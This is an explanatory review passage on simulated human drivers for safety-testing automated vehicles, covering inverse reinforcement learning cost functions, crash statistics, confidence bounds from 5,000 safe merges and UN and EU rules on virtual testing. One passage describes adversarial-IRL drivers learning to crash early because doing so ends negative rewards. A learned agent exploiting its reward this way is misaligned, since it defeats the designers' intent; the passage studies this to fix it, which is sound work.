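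For a simulated driver with $w = 0.1$, staying in the right lane still has a slightly lower total cost, so the driver catches up with the truck. Suppose hitting the truck adds 10 to the closeness score, while braking adds 4 to the total cost because of lost speed. With a weight of 0.1, the collision adds only 1 to the total cost, so the driver doesn't brake. With a hand-picked weight of 1, it would add 10, and the driver would brake. Many of the simulated drivers that collided had weights learned from a lane change of this kind. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that when the cost function is flawed, weights learned by IRL can produce a worse driver than hand-picked weights.

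*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* reports the opposite for a different cost function. Weights learned from recordings led to more human-like plans than weights tuned by hand from an expert's experience. Maximum entropy did only marginally better than an older IRL method, so the main gain came from learning the weights rather than from the choice of IRL method. But the weights were used only to choose among candidate plans, and Huang and colleagues likewise used theirs to rank ready-made trajectories. A poor weight does less damage when every candidate is reasonable than when it controls the car directly.

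### Features, foresight and exact minimising

Siebinga and colleagues blame most of the collisions on the closeness feature and expect other IRL drivers with similar features to have the same problem. The feature depends only on position, so a car 20 metres ahead incurs the same penalty whether the driver is gaining on it or falling behind. People moving into a faster lane often pass close to cars that pose little danger, and the feature penalises these cars as heavily as dangerous ones in the same position. Siebinga and colleagues suggest basing it on time to collision instead. The collision penalty that Le and Malikopoulos use for merges also depends only on the cars' positions, so it may distort weights in the same way.

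The model also has no penalty for harsh acceleration. *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions* (Naumann, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier cost functions and found that all of them included such a penalty. Siebinga and colleagues instead limited the simulated cars to the most extreme accelerations in highD. The cars could speed up at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, but brake at no more than 6.6 m/s². A driver could reach top speed almost instantly without penalty, then have trouble slowing down in time.

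Even with better features, one set of weights may not work in every situation. Naumann and colleagues learned weights from recordings of people driving along a lane, turning right and stopping. The weights differed greatly between these situations, even though the analysis left out interactions with other traffic. In right turns, the weight on staying near the middle of the lane was very large. They suspect that this is because turning takes more acceleration than driving straight on, so the model would prefer not to turn without a large weight on following the lane, and that it has little to do with what people care about. A merging driver's weights could similarly reflect the need to leave the ramp, and a tester who changed them to create a calmer driver might get one who never merges.

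The short planning period explains other failures, including the missed lane changes around distant trucks. The period is 0.2 seconds, in which a car travels about six metres at the average speed in these recordings. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of planning steps from Sadigh and colleagues but the length of each step from highD's frame rate, and they acknowledge that the resulting period is very short. They also cut the demonstrations into 0.2-second pieces for fitting. Naumann and colleagues explain that short pieces can mislead. For example, braking for a stop sign looks pointless in a piece that ends before the sign. They recommend pieces that end when the driver has nothing left to correct, so that the reasons for the driver's actions fall within the piece.

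A short planning period also makes it harder to design a good closeness feature. A driver who is closing on a truck at 8 m/s needs 4.8 metres to match its speed, even with the hardest braking allowed. Over 0.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by only 1.6 metres, so by the time a collision appears in the plan, it is too late to avoid it. The closeness feature therefore has to extend well beyond the other vehicle, so it also penalises an ordinary lane change into a gap. With a two-second plan, as in Le and Malikopoulos's work, a modeller could reserve the penalty for real danger.

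Fewer of the failures come from minimising a cost. In the truck example, a model with a closeness weight of 0.1 gives the lane change a probability of 48%, but a simulated driver who always takes the lowest-cost option never makes it. One who chose randomly, using the probabilities assumed in the fitting, would change lanes about half the time. Siebinga and colleagues suggest adding this kind of randomness. It would recover some of the missing lane changes but wouldn't prevent the collisions, because the model would still give hitting the truck a lower cost than braking.

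People let their following distance drift, which is stronger evidence that they don't exactly minimise a cost function. A driver who continuously minimised one would keep correcting the gap, whereas the drift fits the view that drivers act only when the gap becomes uncomfortable. But people also misjudge distances and react late, so even a driver trying to minimise a cost function could let the gap drift.

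The 40.2% figure may not apply to highway merges. A driver on a ramp eventually has to merge, which gives a planner a goal that the lane-change model lacked. But every merge brings cars close together, so a poor closeness feature could distort the weights even more. Tian and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since their best IRL model reproduced 93% of the decisions about who yields, although in only 15 test merges. One demonstration per driver is very little data for estimating four weights, but Siebinga and colleagues expect more data to help only slightly if the features stay the same.

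### IRL drivers among other simulated drivers

In the highD test, one simulated driver acted freely while the others followed a recording. A driver for closed-loop simulation also has to cope with other simulated drivers. Among the HAD-Gen drivers that Wang and colleagues trained together, 6.91% of the normal ones collided and 2.08% left the road. That is a big improvement on Siebinga and colleagues' drivers, 41.7% of which did one or the other. HAD-Gen drivers learn from the long-term results of their actions, which probably helps, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much. HAD-Gen's collision rate is still far too high for ordinary highway traffic.

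Some recent IRL drivers replace the list of features with a neural network. In this approach, called adversarial IRL, the network estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from a recording of a person, and the simulated driver learns to maximise the reward

$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D) .$$

This reward can teach the driver to crash. If the network gives the driver's actions a 10% chance of being human, each step has a reward of −2.2. A collision ends the run and stops the negative rewards, so crashing early can be the best strategy. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) solved this by adding 5 to the reward for every step, which makes it worthwhile to keep driving.

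The added constant doesn't help if the network becomes too good at spotting simulated drivers. If the network gives an action less than about a 0.7% chance of being human, the reward is negative despite the extra 5. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) likewise describes how drivers trained against a stronger network have less reason to avoid collisions or stay on the road. How carefully a simulated driver behaves therefore depends partly on how well the network can tell it from a person, regardless of how careful the recorded people were.

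Simulated drivers that don't use IRL can crash just as often. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to highD and ran them on a simulated three-lane highway. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the models' speeds, accelerations, distances to the car ahead and relative speeds with those of real drivers. The table shows six of their eight models.

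| Driver model | KL divergence | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network copying human actions | 0.03 | 63.13% | 75.36% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 90.75% | 52.24% |
| Network predicting a range of actions | 0.10 | 49.35% | 41.17% |
| Network with attention to other cars | 0.15 | 44.60% | 4.99% |
| Gipps car-following rule | 0.23 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

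The simple network looks the most human by this measure, and drivers who accelerate at random come second, but both would fail a tactical check. The measure compares each quantity separately, so a driver can score well while braking at the wrong moment. An average distance error is misleading for the same reason.

The three networks choose actions without minimising a cost, yet they crashed more often than the IRL drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' test. A high crash rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence against cost minimising in particular, though the tests were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the networks are worse drivers. The rule-based drivers almost never crashed because their formulas include safe following distances. A modeller could protect an IRL driver similarly by ruling out any plan that leads to a collision, but the low crash rate would then come from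 that rule, not from what the driver had learned from people.

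## What a safety test against simulated drivers shows

How closely simulated drivers must resemble people depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer may be looking for faults in a controller, the software that drives the automated vehicle. A manufacturer may want to know which of two controllers is safer, and a regulator may want to know how often the vehicle will crash on real roads. The same 5,000 simulated merges could be very useful for finding faults but provide almost no information about the real crash rate.

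### Faults, rankings and crash rates

Simulated drivers only need to react plausibly to expose a fault in the controller. Suppose the controller speeds up to pass a ramp car, the ramp driver speeds up too, and the controller fails to brake. The engineer has found a fault, whether one real driver in ten would speed up or one in ten thousand. Implausible reactions waste the engineer's time, because they can cause crashes that no controller could have prevented. Many of the IRL drivers tested on highD crashed with no automated vehicle present, and a test full of such drivers would produce many crashes of this kind. A run of safe merges is weaker evidence than a crash, because the test may have left out the behaviour that would have exposed a fault.

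An engineer comparing two controllers needs the simulation to rank them correctly. Both failure rates can be twice what they would be on the road, as long as the safer controller still has the lower rate. Running both controllers against the same drivers from the same starting positions makes the comparison more precise, since neither gets an easier set of merges.

But the ranking of controllers may depend on the mix of drivers. Suppose controller A fails in 0.1% of merges with conservative drivers and 5% of merges with aggressive ones, while controller B fails in 0.5% of merges with either type. A is safer only if fewer than about 8% of drivers are aggressive. The ranking can also depend on how drivers respond. A controller that pushes in will do well if simulated drivers always brake for it, but it may do badly if real drivers sometimes don't.

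Estimating a crash rate is much harder. Simulated drivers must behave in each way as often as people do, including making mistakes that people make once in thousands of merges. Starting positions and speeds must also occur as often as they do in real traffic, because many mistakes cause a crash only when the gap is small.

### What 5,000 safe merges establish

In their safest setting, Venkatesh and colleagues recorded no unsafe merges in 5,000 runs. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{5000}$. Setting it to 5% gives

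$$(1-p)^{5000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{5000} = 0.06\% .$$

Because the test produced no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.06%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This bound applies only to the simulated population of drivers and starting positions. More runs without a failure would lower it, but it still would not apply to a real ramp.

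The bound is also an average over driving styles. If 2% of the simulated drivers were aggressive, the vehicle met only about 100 of them. A hundred safe merges show only that the failure rate with aggressive drivers is below about 3%, which is a weak bound. If half the drivers were aggressive, the bound for them would be 0.12%.

The mix matters even more once failures occur. If a share $s$ of drivers is aggressive, controller A's overall failure rate is

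$$0.1\% \times (1-s) + 5\% \times s .$$

| Share of aggressive drivers | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.198% |
| 10% | 0.59% |
| 50% | 2.55% |

The controller and the two kinds of driver are the same in every row, yet the highest rate is 13 times the lowest. A modeller who draws weights at random is also choosing the share of aggressive drivers, perhaps without realising it, so the resulting failure rate is not an estimate for any road. It would be better to report a separate rate for each style and combine them using the shares observed on a particular road. With HAD-Gen's seven aggressive vehicles out of 10,080, for example, the overall rate would be 0.103%. But that share is very uncertain, and it is useful only if "aggressive" means the same thing in the recordings and in the simulation.

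Five thousand runs are far too few to confirm that a vehicle meets real-world safety targets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, whereas 5,000 ten-second merges total about 14 hours. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that matching human fatality rates with statistical confidence would require hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing. A simulator could cover that distance, but its crash rate would still depend on the modeller's choice of simulated drivers.

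### Testing a controller on the drivers it learned from

The controller in the Delaware study had another advantage, because its prediction network learned mainly from simulated drivers with randomly chosen weights, and the test used drivers from the same family. This kind of test can reveal bad planning, such as braking too late for a driver whose behaviour the network predicted correctly. It is much less likely to reveal a mistaken assumption about how people drive, because the training and the test share that assumption.

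If every simulated driver who intends to yield starts braking at once, the controller may learn to treat a driver who hasn't braked after half a second as going first. This works with every driver in the test. On a real ramp, a driver who means to yield may wait until the risk feels too high, as the threshold model of the Delft experiment assumes. Each car would then brake to let the other go first.

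The remedy is to test the controller with driver models that were not used in its training and that make different assumptions. For example, a controller trained with simulated drivers that minimise a cost function could be tested with drivers that act only when risk exceeds a threshold, or with neural networks that imitate recorded driving. If the controller becomes unsafe with these drivers, it has probably learned the peculiarities of one model.

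The two language models that Mohammad and colleagues tested had very different crash rates in the same merges, so a controller that was safe with one could still be unsafe with the other.

Good results across several driver models are less convincing if the models have the same gaps. Models fitted to NGSIM or highD, for example, are all based on mostly uneventful traffic. Engineers can also compare the controller's predictions with recorded merges from a ramp that is new to it. This tests the predictions against real drivers, but it doesn't show how those drivers would have responded to the automated vehicle.

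### Mistakes that a cost minimiser doesn't make

A simulated driver that minimises a cost exactly usually has the other car's position and speed and responds immediately. People look away, misjudge how fast a gap is closing, and react late. Making the simulated driver more aggressive doesn't reproduce these mistakes, because an aggressive driver accepts a small gap on purpose and is ready to brake, while a distracted driver may not know the gap exists.

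The random errors in the maximum entropy model don't reproduce them either, because the model makes costly mistakes extremely rare. Suppose a main-road driver has to brake for a merging car, and not braking costs 10 more than braking. The model gives not braking a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10}} \approx 0.0045\% .$$

If real drivers are looking away at the crucial moment in 1% of merges, they fail to brake more than 200 times as often as the simulated driver. A modeller could raise the simulated driver's failure rate to 1% by shrinking all the weights by about half. But the rate of mistakes that score only 2 worse than the right choice would then rise from 12% to 28%. This would make the simulated driver erratic in ordinary traffic, which doesn't match how distracted people drive.

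Late reactions can matter even when the automated vehicle leaves what looks like a reasonable gap. The European Commission's regulation has a rule for vehicles that turn into a road where other traffic has priority. Ideally, the drivers already on that road shouldn't have to slow down. If they do, the vehicle must leave enough room for a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At a closing speed of $\Delta v$, these assumptions imply a time to collision of at least

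$$1.5 + \frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 3} \text{ seconds}.$$

Highway entries come under separate lane-change parameters, but the same arithmetic is useful there. In the earlier example, a car joins at 10 m/s, 12 metres ahead of one travelling at 14 m/s. The time to collision is 3 seconds, above the minimum of about 2.2, so the merge would satisfy the rule. If the joining car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 6 metres before the other driver reacts and by another 2.7 metres during braking, leaving 3.3 metres. If the driver reacts after 2.5 seconds instead, only 2 metres remain when braking starts, and braking at 3 m/s² leads to a collision at a relative speed of 2 m/s. The driver could avoid this by braking harder, but a simulation whose drivers always react promptly would never test whether that happens.

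Engineers can add such mistakes by delaying a simulated driver's reactions, distorting the perceived speed of the other car, or making the driver ignore it for a second or two. This is enough to find faults, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often people make these mistakes at merges. If 1% of drivers react too late, and independently 5% of gaps are small enough for this to cause a crash, late reactions alone cause crashes in 0.05% of merges. That is close to the 0.06% upper bound from 5,000 runs without a crash, and such crashes might have been impossible in those runs.

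### The case for deliberately harsh drivers

A tester can reply that realism is the wrong standard for much of this work, because drivers who closely match uneventful recordings will rarely challenge the vehicle. Extreme reward weights are an easy way to produce more difficult encounters. The European Commission similarly says that the parameters of critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed" in databases, although they should cover reasonably foreseeable values.

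Harsh tests can also make the mix of drivers less important. If controller A failed in at most 0.1% of merges with aggressive drivers and at most 0.1% of merges with conservative ones, its overall failure rate could not exceed 0.1%, whatever the share of aggressive drivers on the ramp. This is a strong argument for testing with a wide range of weights, but it applies only to the kinds of behaviour that the range includes. Drivers who brake to a stop, change their minds or fail to notice the vehicle may cause trouble without being aggressive.

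Some simulated drivers will also drive so aggressively that no vehicle could avoid a collision with them. The regulation addresses this for vehicles that cut in. It assumes that most automated vehicles need 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach their full braking of 6 m/s². An automated vehicle travelling 20 km/h faster than the car cutting in must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above 0.71 seconds. At a difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A tester could use similar limits to separate crashes that reveal a fault from those that were practically unavoidable.

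A controller can also pass a harsh test by being too cautious. If it predicts that every driver will push in, it may wait on the ramp until the road is empty. The regulation requires vehicles to avoid disrupting traffic and to match its speed when entering a motorway, so testers should measure lost time and failed merges as well as crashes.

Testing against aggressive drivers is therefore a good way to find faults but a less reliable way to choose between controllers. In the earlier comparison, a test in which half the drivers were aggressive would favour controller B by a factor of five, even if A were safer on a road where only 2% of drivers were aggressive. The failure rate in such a test is a poor estimate of the crash rate on the road.

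### What regulators require

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with different approval systems. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations. For a merging test, those limitations should include the human errors that the simulated drivers don't make and the range of reward weights that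 wasn't tested.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair as saying that the draft rules relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Simulated merges could form part of that evidence, but 5,000 safe runs would not be enough on their own to prove the case.

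The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define and apply this standard. They could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour in other ways, and the guidance would not favour any one approach. The proposal also calls for data on human drivers to be selected, processed and interpreted appropriately.

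The reference driver should pay attention and drive well, but the simulated traffic should include drivers who don't. Using one model for both could make the standard too low or the test too easy.

Manufacturers need to check the simulated driver against people. In the Delft merging task, the language model o3 never crashed, while Gemini crashed in a quarter of its trials. A vehicle that crashed as often as the participants would look worse than human if o3 were the reference, and one that crashed in 20% of trials would look better than human if Gemini were. Neither model is an official reference, and the experiment was much simpler than a real merge, but the comparison shows how a bad reference could change the result of a safety test.

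The EU regulation is more specific about scenarios. Manufacturers must provide evidence for their assumptions, for instance from data collection, real accidents or evaluations of realistic driving behaviour. If they depart from the prescribed parameters, they must support their choices with monitoring data from vehicles in service. A manufacturer who relied on randomly weighted drivers would therefore have trouble justifying that choice without at least reporting the range of weights, and Venkatesh and colleagues don't report it.

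The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds tests for automated valet parking. In one, another vehicle reaches a junction, crossing or merging area at about the same time as the automated vehicle, which must respect the right of way. This resembles the conflict on a highway ramp, but automated parking is limited to 30 km/h, and the test concerns obeying a priority rule rather than negotiating without one.

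Regulators haven't yet settled how much to trust simulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on replacing some physical tests with virtual ones left questions about credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved. Each participating country also decides through its own process whether to incorporate a UN global technical regulation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

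### From simulation to the road

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. These differences can cause false confidence, when failures that happen on the road don't appear in simulation, or false alarms, when simulation produces failures that don't happen on the road. Of the 235 studies, 50 address the realism of surrounding traffic, and only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions or time to collision.

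Only one study in the review compares how people drive in a real car with how they drive in a virtual-reality scenario. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have relevant results that it doesn't include. Still, one study is very little evidence on a question that affects every driver model fitted to people in a simulator.

Of the 195 studies that included other road users, 89 used a recorded dataset. Recordings can't show how people would have reacted to a vehicle that drove differently. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under such changes as a requirement that earlier surveys neglected.

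Another approach is to test with real equipment. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 56 studies that did this, for instance by surrounding a real vehicle with virtual traffic. This removes some errors in how the simulator represents the vehicle, but virtual drivers still need a driver model. Only three of the studies used a human-in-the-loop technique, in which a live person takes part.

Since crashes are rare, testers may also want to compare near misses in simulation and on the road. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation from October 2026 that tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a collection of recorded everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of crashes from normal driving. Both measures are therefore informative, but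 neither is an exact substitute for a crash count. They would also mislead a tester if simulated drivers kept realistic distances but failed to brake when people would.

Lambertenghi and colleagues do not show that making simulated traffic more realistic brings test results closer to results on the road. A more direct check for merging would be to run the same controller against simulated drivers and then against people, in a driving simulator or at low speed on a test track, and see whether it has trouble in the same encounters.
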